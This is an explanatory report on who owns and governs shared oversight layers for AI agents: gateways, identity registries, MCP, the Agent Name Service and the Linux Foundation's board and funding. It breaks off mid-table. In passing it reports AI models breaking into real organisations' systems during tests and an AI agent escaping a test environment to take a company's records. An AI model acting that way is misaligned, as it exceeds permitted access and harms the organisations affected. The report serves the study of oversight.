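# Who should own the shared systems that oversee deployed AI agents

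## What are the shared layers that oversee AI agents, and what makes one a chokepoint?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as calling software tools, sending messages or paying for things. An oversight layer is a system outside the agent that identifies it, checks its actions, records them or can stop them. Many firms run such layers only for their own agents, but other layers are shared by agents from thousands of firms. These agents may all appear in one registry, a maintained list that others consult before trusting an agent. Or they may send their requests through one company's gateway, a server between agents and their tools that allows or refuses each request. Once many people depend on a shared layer, its owner has some power over all of them, and nobody has settled who that owner should be.

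*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares outside oversight of agents to road safety. Training changes how a person drives, while traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras act on every driver, well trained or not. The paper uses "agent infrastructure" to mean technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that tie actions to an agent and to the person or company behind it, shape how agents deal with others, and detect or undo harm. It uses "oversight layer" more narrowly, for a monitor combined with a control that lets someone intervene. The wider term, which also covers identity and records, suits the question of ownership better, because a body that can withdraw an agent's identity can stop it as surely as one that can block its payments.

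Events in 2026 showed the risk of relying on the agent alone. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and concluded that its models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. The incidents are weak evidence about everyday use, because the models ran without the safeguards that come with released products. But they show that an agent can misjudge what is harmless, and a check outside the agent need not depend on that judgement.

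### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a furniture maker with forty staff uses an agent for purchasing. A timber supplier sends an invoice for £4,200. The agent matches it to an order and proposes to pay. The proposal must pass through several systems before any money reaches the supplier's bank account.

The agent begins by presenting a credential, a piece of signed data that shows which agent it is and for whom it acts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that "identity" can mean: the trained model, which many other firms may also use; this firm's set-up of it, with its instructions and tools; the process running on a server at this moment; and the authority that a person or company has delegated. For a payment, the delegated authority matters most, since an agent has no legal standing of its own. That authority should narrow as it passes from one agent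 to another. If the purchasing agent hands the job to a helper agent, the helper should receive permission to pay only this invoice. But the paper cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

At this stage, the body that issues agent identities could decline to issue or renew one, and the registry could leave the agent off its list. The gateway or the bank could also refuse to recognise the issuer, even if the credential is valid.

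Knowing who is asking does not settle whether the payment may go ahead. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, keep authentication, which establishes identity, apart from authorization, which settles whether policy and delegated authority permit this particular request. A buyer in the workshop may ask for a payment that the firm's own policy forbids. In the example, authorization happens at the gateway. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, describes a system whose rules fall into six groups, and for the invoice they come down to six questions:

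- Has the credential expired?
- May a purchasing agent use the payment tool?
- Is £4,200 under the limit?
- Is the destination account on the list of approved suppliers?
- How many payments has the agent already made this hour?
- Which grant, from which person, authorises this one?

Besides yes and no, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third outcome, review, for an action that is lawful but consequential. A person decides, and the record includes both the decision and the agent's proposal. *Mandato* (2026), a gateway design built around digitally signed mandates, holds the payment while a person reviews the proposed call alongside the clause of the mandate that triggered the pause. So the furniture maker can refuse the payment through the policy it wrote or through its finance staff, and the gateway's operator can also refuse it, for instance because the firm has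 broken the terms of service.

The request then reaches the bank, which checks for insufficient funds and signs of fraud, as it would for any customer. The bank can refuse a payment that every earlier system approved. These checks are much older than AI agents. Chan and colleagues treat account freezes and requests for further review as a model for newer layers.

Every decision, including a refusal, leaves a log entry. In Shaw's system each entry contains a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so an auditor can detect a change to an old record. The log keeper doesn't decide whether payments go through, but the system seals the entry before it returns the decision, so a log that accepted no entries could also hold up the timber money. The keeper may also refuse to show the record to a supplier who disputes what happened. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful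 adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries told organisations to establish "ongoing visibility" over their agents, and without a log organisations have little to inspect.

A week later the bookkeeper finds that the agent has paid the same invoice twice. The firm asks the issuer for revocation, which means withdrawing an identity or permission so that others stop accepting it. The issuer might be slow or refuse. It might also revoke an agent's identity over the owner's objection, which is a much greater power. Revocation takes effect only where others check for it, so a bank that never consults the list will go on accepting the agent. Revocation also doesn't recover the second £4,200. For that, the firm needs what Chan and colleagues call a rollback, which would require the bank or the supplier to cooperate.

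### Deciding, enforcing, and where the check sits

The gateway in the example does two jobs that engineers usually separate. A policy decision point evaluates the rules to reach a decision. A policy enforcement point receives the request and forwards it or holds it back according to that decision. Both terms come from access control, and the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines them similarly. Card payments have the same split. When a shop's terminal shows "declined", it is displaying a decision made by the bank that issued the card.

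*Mandato* keeps its enforcement component as small as possible and leaves the decision component to check mandates, revocations and quotas. In Shaw's system, a single decision point serves four different places where its decisions are enforced. A hundred firms could therefore each run their own gateway but all rely on one vendor's decision service, and counting gateways would miss that concentration. But a decision service's answers are only advice until an enforcement point applies them.

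A check can sit in several places, and each gives a different party control:

- Inside the agent's code, a wrapper around each tool consults the decision point before the tool runs. The firm that builds or deploys the agent controls it. In Shaw's system the wrapper has access to every detail of the call except its network destination.
- At a gateway, the check covers whatever the agent sends to the tools behind it. The tool's name and the details of the call are available there, and the gateway's operator is in control.
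- On the network, a proxy examines outgoing traffic, including traffic from agents whose code the firm does not control. It has the destination and the main fields of the message. Control lies with whoever runs that stretch of network, perhaps a cloud provider.

Coding agents often have another place for oversight, a hook that runs before each tool call. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues for putting controls in the network, because a central control there can observe every outbound flow without relying on the agent. Wrappers are the least shared of these arrangements because each developer installs a separate copy, whereas a gateway or proxy can serve many firms at once.

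### Standard, software and service

People often use "the protocol" to mean a document, some code and a running machine without distinguishing them, as with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. As a standard, MCP is a text that specifies the form of the messages between the furniture maker's purchasing application and a server in front of the payment system, but it cannot itself block an invoice. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that the specification defines how the parties communicate but does not itself enforce authentication, authorization or access control.

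Software is the code that implements the standard. If its licence is open, anyone may copy the code and develop it independently, which programmers call a fork. The service is one running copy of the software at a known address, with its signing keys, list of live credentials, stored logs and on-call engineers. Forking the code does not copy any of these. If the furniture maker's gateway provider closed, the standard would survive and the code might too, but the next day's payments would not go out.

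A standard's text and code can therefore be open while one company runs the only service that matters. A standard can also spread widely with no single service in the middle. Surapani and colleagues, for example, cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. No single document governs everything, either. Otsuka and colleagues compared the main standards and guidelines for agent identity and found none that covers the whole life of an identity, from issue to withdrawal.

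### The four powers of ownership

Owning an oversight layer can mean holding any of four powers, and different bodies may hold different ones. In the table, four separate organisations hold these powers over a shared gateway that the furniture maker and many other firms use. The foundation in the table is a nonprofit that holds a project's trademarks and other assets and decides how the project is governed.

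| Power | What it includes | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The text of the standard and the conditions for taking part | A standards body whose members come from many companies |
| Maintaining the software | Repairing faults, reviewing changes, publishing new versions | A foundation |
| Operating the service | Running the servers, keys and logs day and night | A cloud company |
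| Enforcing decisions | Making a refusal or an expulsion stick | The banks, if they accept agents' payment requests only through gateways in good standing |

The power to enforce decisions is different from the enforcement point described above, which is machinery that stops one payment. A body has this power if it can make everyone else respect a ruling, as browser makers do when they stop trusting an issuer of website certificates.

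This division determines who can fix a problem. If the furniture maker thinks the shared rule on new suppliers is too strict, it has to persuade the standards body to change it. The foundation handles faults in the code, and the cloud company handles outages. If the banks stop accepting the gateway, none of the other three can restore the payments by itself. One company may hold all four powers, or it may give some away and keep the most important one. For example, a firm could donate its gateway code to a foundation, handing over maintenance and perhaps control of the rules, but still run the only copy that customers use.

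### Tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an oversight layer that many agents must pass through and cannot easily avoid or replace. Four tests help distinguish a chokepoint from a layer that is merely popular.

Traffic is the easiest to measure, provided one specifies the kind of action. A layer's share is the fraction of the relevant agents' actions of that kind that pass through it. The furniture maker's private gateway handles all of the firm's own payments but only a tiny fraction of the country's. A gateway that carried 70% of all supplier payments by agents would be much more of a chokepoint by this measure. A larger share makes oversight more thorough, but it also gives the overseer more power. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* adopts the principle from earlier network research that a network policy is effective only if all traffic passes through the enforcement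 point. *Mandato* applies this principle by having the tool servers behind the gateway accept connections only from the gateway.

Switching to another provider can also be hard. To change gateways, the furniture maker would have to obtain new credentials, rewrite its payment rules, move or abandon its old logs and persuade its bank to accept the new gateway. Some of the difficulty is beyond the firm's control. Chan and colleagues note that leaving a common protocol can mean losing important traffic, and that the benefits of a move may arrive only once enough others have moved too. Their example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic. The protocol does not verify the routes that networks announce, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. A verifiable version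 exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

A layer can be a chokepoint even when switching costs are low, because there may be no viable rival to switch to. A new identity service might offer better checks at half the price and still fail because no bank recognises its credentials. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant provider could gain from this kind of incompatibility, and compare it with a restaurant that cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. They also observe that a firm benefits from monitoring or rollbacks even if few others adopt them, whereas an agent's ID is useful only if other parties can recognise it. Chokepoints are therefore more likely to form around identity and registries than around the gateway a firm chooses for its own agents.

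The remaining test is what happens when the layer goes down. A system that fails closed stops the agents, so no payment leaves, and one that fails open lets them continue unchecked. *Mandato*'s enforcement component fails closed, while Shaw's system by default lets the call proceed and raises an alert. For one furniture maker, an outage means a late payment or an unexamined one. If ten thousand firms share the layer, an hour's outage either stops all their purchasing agents at once or lets them all spend money with no check. A layer whose outage would disturb hardly anyone is not a chokepoint, whatever its market share.

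By these tests, the furniture maker's private gateway is not a chokepoint, but a registry that every bank consults before accepting an agent almost certainly is. A written standard is an odd case because it can be very hard to leave, yet it cannot have an outage and nobody can use it to block a particular invoice.

### Capture, underfunding and accountability

A body is captured when the parties it should restrain or serve neutrally come to control it. TRUSTe, now TrustArc, certified the privacy practices of websites. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that it often did none of the checks it claimed to make, and other research finding that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. They offer the case as a warning about certifiers that are incompetent, captured or idle. The argument for calling it capture is that the websites TRUSTe inspected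 were also its paying customers.

A shared system is underfunded when its users would together gain more from extra upkeep than that upkeep would cost. Suppose 2,000 firms rely on a shared revocation list, and each would save £50 a year if an engineer watched it overnight. Together they would save £100,000, which is more than the £60,000 that night cover costs. But no single firm will spend £60,000 to save £50, and each can hope that the others will pay. An AI company may earn money from transactions that a user would like to limit, which Chan and colleagues see as a separate reason to doubt that markets will supply enough oversight.

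Accountability is a duty to explain decisions, combined with someone's power to correct them or punish whoever made them. Suppose the shared gateway wrongly refuses the furniture maker's timber payment and the supplier stops delivering. The operator can meet its duty by fully explaining the refusal to the furniture maker, but accountability also requires a court, regulator or arbitrator that can order the operator to release the payment or pay for the week the workshop stood idle.

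## Who owns the oversight layers today?

In late 2026 no single body owns the systems that oversee AI agents. The Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, holds several of the best-known standards for connecting and identifying agents. Companies run the services that use those standards, and some sell oversight systems with no foundation involved.

The Linux Foundation presents itself as a neutral host. When it took on the Agent Name Service, an identity standard, on 10 November 2026, its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, described a common basis for trust that the whole industry could "adopt, implement and improve together". He had made a similar promise of neutral governance in August, when the foundation accepted TRACE, a standard for evidence about running agents. These promises cover specifications and code, but do not commit the foundation to running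 servers, guarding signing keys or repairing a service at night.

Several of the projects are part of the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025. It began with three projects and had ten by October 2026, according to *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026).

### Connecting agents to tools and to each other

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to replace the separate connection that developers had to write for every new data source (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). An AI application contains an MCP client, which requests a list of tools from a server. The list describes each tool and the inputs it needs. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call to the server, which returns the result. The furniture maker's application might read orders through one server and request payments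 through another.

Until July 2026, some servers had to keep track of a client's earlier requests. Each request now includes everything needed to process it, so any free machine can handle the next one, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

The MCP specification and its software development kits, the ready-made code for adding MCP to a program, are open. Anthropic gave the project to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, but David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer who helped create the protocol, is still a lead maintainer. The maintainers can change the standard but cannot stop a tool call in progress. The firm that runs the server can refuse the call, and the maker of the application can decline to connect to that server.

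Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started in 2025, is an open standard for messages between agents. An agent publishes a card, a small file that lists its skills, its address and the login method it accepts. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives progress reports and a result. The purchasing agent could ask the timber supplier's agent when the oak will arrive, without either firm opening its internal tools to the other. Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists A2A alongside MCP. Each firm runs its own agents and decides whose messages to answer.

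### Agent Name Service, step by step

An A2A card gives a caller an agent's address but doesn't verify that the agent belongs to the timber supplier. On 30 October 2026, an AI security agent that had escaped a researcher's test environment took records from WorkOS, a company that sells login software. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that WorkOS learned whose agent it was only because the researcher wrote to the company. A naming system would have helped only if WorkOS's systems had rejected agents without a recognised name.

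The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent's identity to a domain name. It came out of GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, set out the mechanism in an April draft. The project's current specification fills seven documents, which Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* still describes as drafts. For the timber supplier's invoicing agent, the April design works like this:

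1. The supplier chooses an address for the agent under a domain name that it already owns. The agent's full ANS name combines that address with a version number. Every change to the software needs a new number and a new registration.
2. The supplier applies to a registration authority, which asks it to place a code in the domain's records or on its website. Only someone who controls the domain can do this. The authority then arranges two certificates. An ordinary public certificate authority vouches for the address, and a private one vouches for this exact version of the agent.
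3. The supplier publishes records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. The records tell callers which protocols the agent supports, what its certificate's fingerprint is and where to find its entry in a public log.
4. The registration authority signs the registration and sends it to the log, which accepts additions but no deletions. The log hashes its entries together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root fingerprint stands for everything. Proving that an entry is among *n* others takes about log₂ *n* fingerprints, or 30 for a billion entries. A change to an old entry would change the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root could detect it.
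5. The purchasing agent decides how much to check. "Bronze" means the ordinary certificate alone. "Silver" adds a comparison with the fingerprint in DNS, and "Gold" adds proof from the log.

The order of the third and fourth steps varies. In the April design, the log entry comes before publication in DNS, but GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* puts the log entry last.

Even a Gold check does not necessarily prove a company's legal identity, because basic registration requires only control of a domain. A fraudster can register a look-alike domain and pass every check for it. The purchasing agent must already know the supplier's correct domain or look for an optional company identifier. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that ANS lets a business verify whether an agent's software matches its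 registered version. That claim goes further than the draft supports. The design records which version the supplier declared, but Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what is actually running to future work.

ANS also leaves permissions to others. The registration authority's strongest power is revocation, which the draft requires when the authority detects that control of the domain has changed.

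### Who runs the live name service

The Linux Foundation's adoption of ANS put a technical steering committee in charge of the specification but did not move the live service. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents* describes the company's own registry of agents, which has a public log at a GoDaddy address. Firms register through GoDaddy's API, and GoDaddy's public certificate authority issues the ordinary certificates for firms that do not bring their own.

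This arrangement fits poorly with the case for a foundation. Sine argues that the internet grew on shared infrastructure "that no one company controlled" and that agents need the same. In June the Linux Foundation announced a federated identity layer that would not rely on "centralized or proprietary registries". The design allows this because anyone may run a registration authority or a log, and the project supplies open software for doing so.

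But a rival's certificates are of little use until other agents accept them. Courtney and colleagues describe an opening phase in which the project's software kit installs the root certificate of a single registration authority, so agents trust certificates issued under it. Later the kit would fetch a list of all compliant authorities from a federation registry. Whoever keeps that list will decide which operators can compete, regardless of how the code is licensed. The April draft left name allocation, fees, disputes and care of the root certificate to a future governance paper.

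Courtney and colleagues also warn that if one operator runs both the registration authority and the log, as GoDaddy's service does, a compromised operator could forge events "with no independent check". They propose posting the log's root fingerprint to an outside ledger or giving the two jobs to different organisations.

### Discovery, gateways and runtime evidence

The purchasing agent may need to find a supplier before it can check the supplier's identity. AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started and later gave to the Linux Foundation, provides open software for finding, identifying and connecting agents. Its Agent Directory Service holds records of what agents can do, so a caller can search by skill instead of by name. The directory can now verify ANS identities. Its operator has some power over what searchers find, but leaving an agent out does not stop anyone who already has its address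 from contacting it.

DNS-AID is less centralized because each domain owner publishes its agents' locations in DNS. The network company Infoblox developed it, and the Linux Foundation (2026) launched it as a project in May, with GoDaddy and Cloudflare among the first members. Domain owners write their own records, so no directory operator has to approve them, but the company that hosts the records could still fail to serve them.

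The gateway layer includes agentgateway, open-source software from the company Solo.io that now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation. It works like the gateway in the invoice example and handles requests to both models and tools. The furniture maker could run a copy itself or pay a cloud company to run one. The rules, logs and keys of each running copy are private. The foundation sees none of the copy's traffic and cannot release a payment that the gateway has blocked.

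TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, covers what happened while an agent ran. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it. A TRACE record binds together the software, the machine environment, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools used. The evidence relies on hardware attestation, in which a processor typically takes a fingerprint of the software loaded into a protected area and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An auditor can then check the record without trusting the cloud company that ran the agent.

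TRACE's record format is open, but the chips are proprietary, so an auditor who relies on an attested record still depends on the chipmaker to keep its keys safe and to identify which processors remain trustworthy. Moving the specification to a foundation does not remove that dependence. TRACE also supplies evidence during or after the work, so it does not block an action unless a gateway, customer or regulator requires a valid record first.

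### Systems that companies run themselves

Permission management is mostly controlled by companies. Many employers use Microsoft's Entra directory for staff logins, and Microsoft Entra Agent ID extends that directory to cover AI agents. Each agent gets its own identity, and an administrator can limit its access or disable it. The system supports open login standards, but Microsoft owns the directory and the service. In June 2026, MCP's maintainers added an extension that lets employers use their existing login system to control access to MCP servers. An employer that uses the extension leaves more decisions to its login provider.

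OpenAI Frontier covers more of an agent's work. Stanley's *Who Governs the Agents?* describes a platform that combines a place to run agents, shared business information, identity and permission controls, and performance tests. Frontier accepts agents that use models from OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI oversees its rivals' products and has an obvious conflict of interest. Customers set permissions within the proprietary platform, but OpenAI writes the software and runs the service.

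Cloudflare, whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, verifies agents when they visit a site. The agent's operator publishes a public key and signs each web request with the matching private key. Cloudflare checks the signature, and the website's owner chooses whether to admit that kind of agent. The signing method is an open proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, but Cloudflare owns its list of recognised agents and its tools for detecting unrecognised ones.

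Card networks have built schemes for agents that shop. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their requests so that merchants can tell them from hostile bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. Visa has published its specification, but each network decides which agents to approve, and the payment systems behind both schemes are closed.

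The table below shows who holds each of the four powers of ownership. For open software that each firm configures, the first column of powers refers to the shared standard or code, and the last refers to whoever can enforce a refusal.

| Layer and system | Writes the rules | Maintains the software | Operates the service | Can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection: MCP | MCP maintainers, under the Agentic AI Foundation | MCP maintainers and contributors | Each firm with a server or application | Server owners and application makers |
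| Connection: A2A | A2A project, under the Agentic AI Foundation | A2A contributors | Each firm with an agent | The agent's owner on either side |
| Identity: ANS | Technical steering committee, under the Linux Foundation | ANS project teams | GoDaddy; others may do so | Registration authorities, and anyone who insists on an ANS identity |
| Discovery: AGNTCY | AGNTCY project, under the Linux Foundation | AGNTCY contributors | Directory operators | Directory operators, over listings only |
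| Gateway: agentgateway | Agentgateway project; each firm sets its own policy | Agentgateway contributors | The firm or its cloud supplier | The gateway's operator |
| Runtime evidence: TRACE | TRACE project, under the Linux Foundation | TRACE contributors | Firms and clouds with suitable chips | Anyone who demands a record before dealing |
| Permissions: Entra Agent ID | Microsoft; customers set policy | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft and the customer |
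| Permissions: OpenAI Frontier | OpenAI; customers set policy | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and the customer |
| Web access: Cloudflare | Cloudflare, with an open signing method | Cloudflare | Cloudflare | Cloudflare and the website's owner |
| Payment: card-network schemes | Visa or Mastercard | Visa or Mastercard | The networks and banks | The networks and banks |

A firm can use identity and permission systems to find out which agent acted and what its settings allowed, but not who must pay for a mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to MCP, A2A and identity platforms such as Entra Agent ID. An administrator may have authorised the purchasing agent correctly in the software without having the legal authority to do so.

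### Which layers are already chokepoints

MCP has the largest adoption figures. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. A tool maker that abandoned MCP would still lose many potential customers. But MCP is a written standard with no central service, so it isn't a chokepoint.

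The official registry of MCP servers looks more like one. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from the little-known tracking site AgentMarketIndex, counts 78,140 servers, nearly all from that registry. It has install figures for fewer than a third of them. Within that group, installs are concentrated in a few popular packages, with ten listings accounting for about 65%. The registry is still only a candidate, because an agent can use a server that the registry has never listed.

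ChatGPT is a stronger candidate. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, its users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. That growth doesn't show ChatGPT's share of all agents' calls, and it would be less impressive if the January figure was small. But a tool maker that wants to reach ChatGPT's users has to go through OpenAI.

ANS is only a candidate. Eleven organisations back it, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce, but backing a standard does not mean turning away agents that lack an ANS name. CircleID reports a rival, DNSid, and a June review that found mock cryptography in the ANS reference software. An outage would also do limited harm under the April design, because agents with valid certificates could keep connecting, and a caller that could not reach the log would fall back to the Silver check and record the downgrade. New versions could not register,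 though, so a supplier might have to delay an urgent repair. If banks began to require a Gold check for every payment, the registration authority and the log would both become chokepoints, which is what Courtney and colleagues already call them.

AGNTCY's directory and TRACE have early adopters and sponsors, but no adoption figures show that either passes the traffic test. The agentgateway software would become a candidate only if one cloud company ran it for thousands of firms.

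Entra Agent ID or Frontier can be a chokepoint inside a customer's business if all of the customer's agents must use it. Frontier's early customers include Uber, State Farm, Intuit and Oracle, which shows demand from large firms but doesn't show what share of their agents Frontier oversees. The difficulty of switching may be a stronger reason to consider these products chokepoints. Stanley advises buyers to ask whether they can export their policies and audit records, since a firm that can't would have to rebuild its controls if it switched.

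Cloudflare meets the definition for agents that need the websites behind its network. Only the website's owner, not the visiting agent, can change supplier. In November 2025 a fault in Cloudflare's bot-management system made many sites unreachable, including ChatGPT. Cloudflare's signature scheme for agents is newer and still a candidate, because a site may admit agents that don't sign their requests.

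The card networks were chokepoints before agents began to shop. Any agent that pays by Visa card depends on Visa's network, and a shop that refuses the major cards may lose the sale. The networks' special schemes for agents are not yet chokepoints, because agents can still pay with ordinary stored card details. The furniture maker can avoid both networks by paying its timber invoice through a bank transfer, but a household's shopping agent will often reach a checkout that accepts only cards.

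## Can the companies that pay for a foundation control it?

Several companies that sell AI agents help pay for the Linux Foundation, which hosts MCP, A2A, the Agent Name Service and TRACE. The foundation keeps control of budgets largely separate from control of code, so how much say a company has over what the standards require of its own products depends on which decisions its funding affects.

### How the Linux Foundation works

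The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit trade association under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, not a charity. It must promote the common interests of its industry rather than serve a single firm, and it cannot distribute a surplus to its members. A charity under section 501(c)(3) must serve the public and faces limits on lobbying that trade associations do not. Donors can usually deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, while a company deducts its trade-association dues as a business expense.

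Companies can dominate a charity as well as a trade association, so a foundation's legal form doesn't determine who controls it. The form does affect whether company control counts as a failure. A trade association is supposed to follow its members' wishes, but their control becomes capture when the association also hosts rules that should restrain them, as some rules for overseeing agents should.

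Companies join the Linux Foundation at Platinum, Gold or Silver level. Each Platinum member appoints a director, while Gold and Silver members elect a few directors between them. The board list in the foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) has 23 names, 18 of which appear beside a company, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. Three are at-large directors, who do not represent a member company. The other two are the chair, Nithya Ruff, and Jim Zemlin, who runs the foundation.

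Programmers called maintainers, not these directors, decide which changes go into each project's software. For a large family of projects, the Linux Foundation often creates a directed fund. The fund has its own budget, paying members and governing board but remains part of the foundation. One such fund, the OpenInfra Foundation, supports cloud software. Under its charter, its purpose is to "raise, budget and spend funds", and each project's own charter sets how that project is governed. A Linux Foundation agreement for members of the PyTorch Foundation, which supports software for building AI models, separates money from technical decisions in the same way.

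The Agentic AI Foundation is also a directed fund. When the new foundation launched, the Linux Foundation told The Stack, a technology news site, that it would be set up like the PyTorch Foundation, the OpenInfra Foundation and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts cloud software such as Kubernetes.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

The Linux Foundation forecast revenue of $311.3 million for 2025. Memberships and donations accounted for $133.3 million of that, or 43%. Another $83.6 million came from services to projects, $58.6 million from events and $29.6 million from training. The foundation expected to spend $284.8 million.

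The foundation spent only $8.4 million, just under 3% of its spending, on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system it is named after. Someone who supports the foundation for the sake of Linux could fairly complain about that share, but $181.9 million, or 64%, went to project support across the whole portfolio, which now includes Kubernetes, PyTorch and MCP. Companies also employ many kernel programmers directly, so the $8.4 million is a small part of what companies spend on Linux.

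That is a fairly good answer to the charge of neglecting the kernel, but it doesn't show whether the money goes where users most need it. The forecast gives project support as a single figure, $181.9 million, without separating what paid for repairing software from what paid for meetings and marketing.

The figures also suggest that no single fee gives a company much influence. Top-tier membership in the Agentic AI Foundation costs $350,000 a year, about 0.1% of the Linux Foundation's revenue. One company could not exert much pressure by threatening to leave over a decision. Large members acting together could, since membership fees and donations are the biggest source of income.

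### The 2016 board change

Individuals could once join the Linux Foundation and help elect directors. In January 2016 Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, noticed that they had lost this right. *Garrett* (2016), on the Linux news site LWN, quotes his comparison of the old and new bylaws. The new version barred affiliate members, the class that included individuals, from electing directors. It still permitted at-large directors but no longer required any. The foundation had also renamed its "individual membership" programme, and its members became "supporters".

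Garrett objected mainly to the timing. In September 2015 Karen Sandler, who ran the Software Freedom Conservancy, announced that she would stand for the board. Her organisation was funding a lawsuit that accused VMware, a Linux Foundation member, of violating Linux's licence. The bylaws changed shortly after her announcement, and Garrett speculated that the lawsuit was the reason.

Zemlin replied for the Linux Foundation that the structure of the board had not changed. He said the same directors remained, with the same ratio of corporate to community seats. The board had voted to keep Larry Augustin and Bdale Garbee as at-large directors, and kernel developers still appointed a director of their own. He said the new process was meant to bring the recruitment of community directors into line with that at other leading organisations. He also condemned the sexist abuse that Sandler had received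 online.

Zemlin was right about who sat on the board, but Garrett objected to who chose them. A director elected by individuals can oppose the member companies and still hope to be re-elected, while one chosen by the board needs its goodwill to keep the seat. Garrett inferred the motive only from the sequence of events, so it remains unproven. One LWN reader observed that the board was entitled to amend the bylaws without consulting anyone, but advance notice would have made the change look less suspicious.

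### Who sits on the Agentic AI Foundation's board

The Agentic AI Foundation had 305 members in October 2026, according to its own announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Members' benefits depend on how much they pay. The table shows the Agentic AI Foundation's annual fees for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Fee | Board representation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat for each member |
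| Gold | $200,000 | One elected seat for the whole tier |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | None |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies) | Free | None, and no vote |

The forty-person furniture maker could join at Silver level for $5,000 if it was already in the Linux Foundation, or $10,000 if it wasn't. It could then take part in working groups and nominate people to committees. NIST, the US government's standards agency, joined as an Associate in autumn 2026, so it has less formal power than an online shop that pays for Gold. A nonprofit can pay for a share in the Gold seat, as the Gates Foundation does.

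The Agentic AI Foundation's eight founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Governing Board* page lists eight people. Seven come from Platinum companies, and the eighth, from the e-commerce company Shopify, represents the Gold members. The page lists nobody from the payments company Block, although Block's Platinum membership should give it a seat, which would be the ninth.

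David Nalley of AWS has chaired the Agentic AI Foundation's board since February 2026. Its treasurer, April Kyle Nassi of Google, also sits on the Linux Foundation's main board. The Agentic AI Foundation has no equivalent of the main board's at-large seats, and none of its listed board members represents the public or the people agents act on.

### Counting the votes

AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI plainly sell agents or platforms for building them. They hold five of the eight filled seats (62.5%), or five of nine (56%) if Block's seat is counted. A broader definition that included Cloudflare, which sells tools for running agents, and Shopify, which offers merchants an AI assistant, would raise the share to seven of the eight filled seats (87.5%). Bloomberg is perhaps the closest to an ordinary customer, but it also builds AI into the financial products it sells.

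The Agentic AI Foundation's clearest voting rule covers new projects. Under its procedure for proposals, more than half of all the members of a Technical Committee must support a project before it goes to the governing board for final approval. The committee has eight members, one from each Platinum company (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*), so a project needs five votes. The five companies that plainly sell agents have exactly enough votes to send a project to the board. The other three, Bloomberg, Block and Cloudflare, need at least two of those five to do the same, and at least one to block a project, because blocking takes four votes.

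The published membership terms give no voting threshold for the governing board itself, but we can still work out how many votes a group needs to pass or block a proposal under two common rules, a majority of all seats and two-thirds of all seats. If a board has *n* seats and a proposal needs *q* votes, any group with *n* − *q* + 1 votes can block it.

| Seats | Rule | Votes to pass | Votes to block | The five sellers of agents | The other directors |
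|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (as listed) | More than half | 5 | 4 | Can pass or block | Can do neither |
| 8 (as listed) | Two-thirds | 6 | 3 | Can block only | Can block only |
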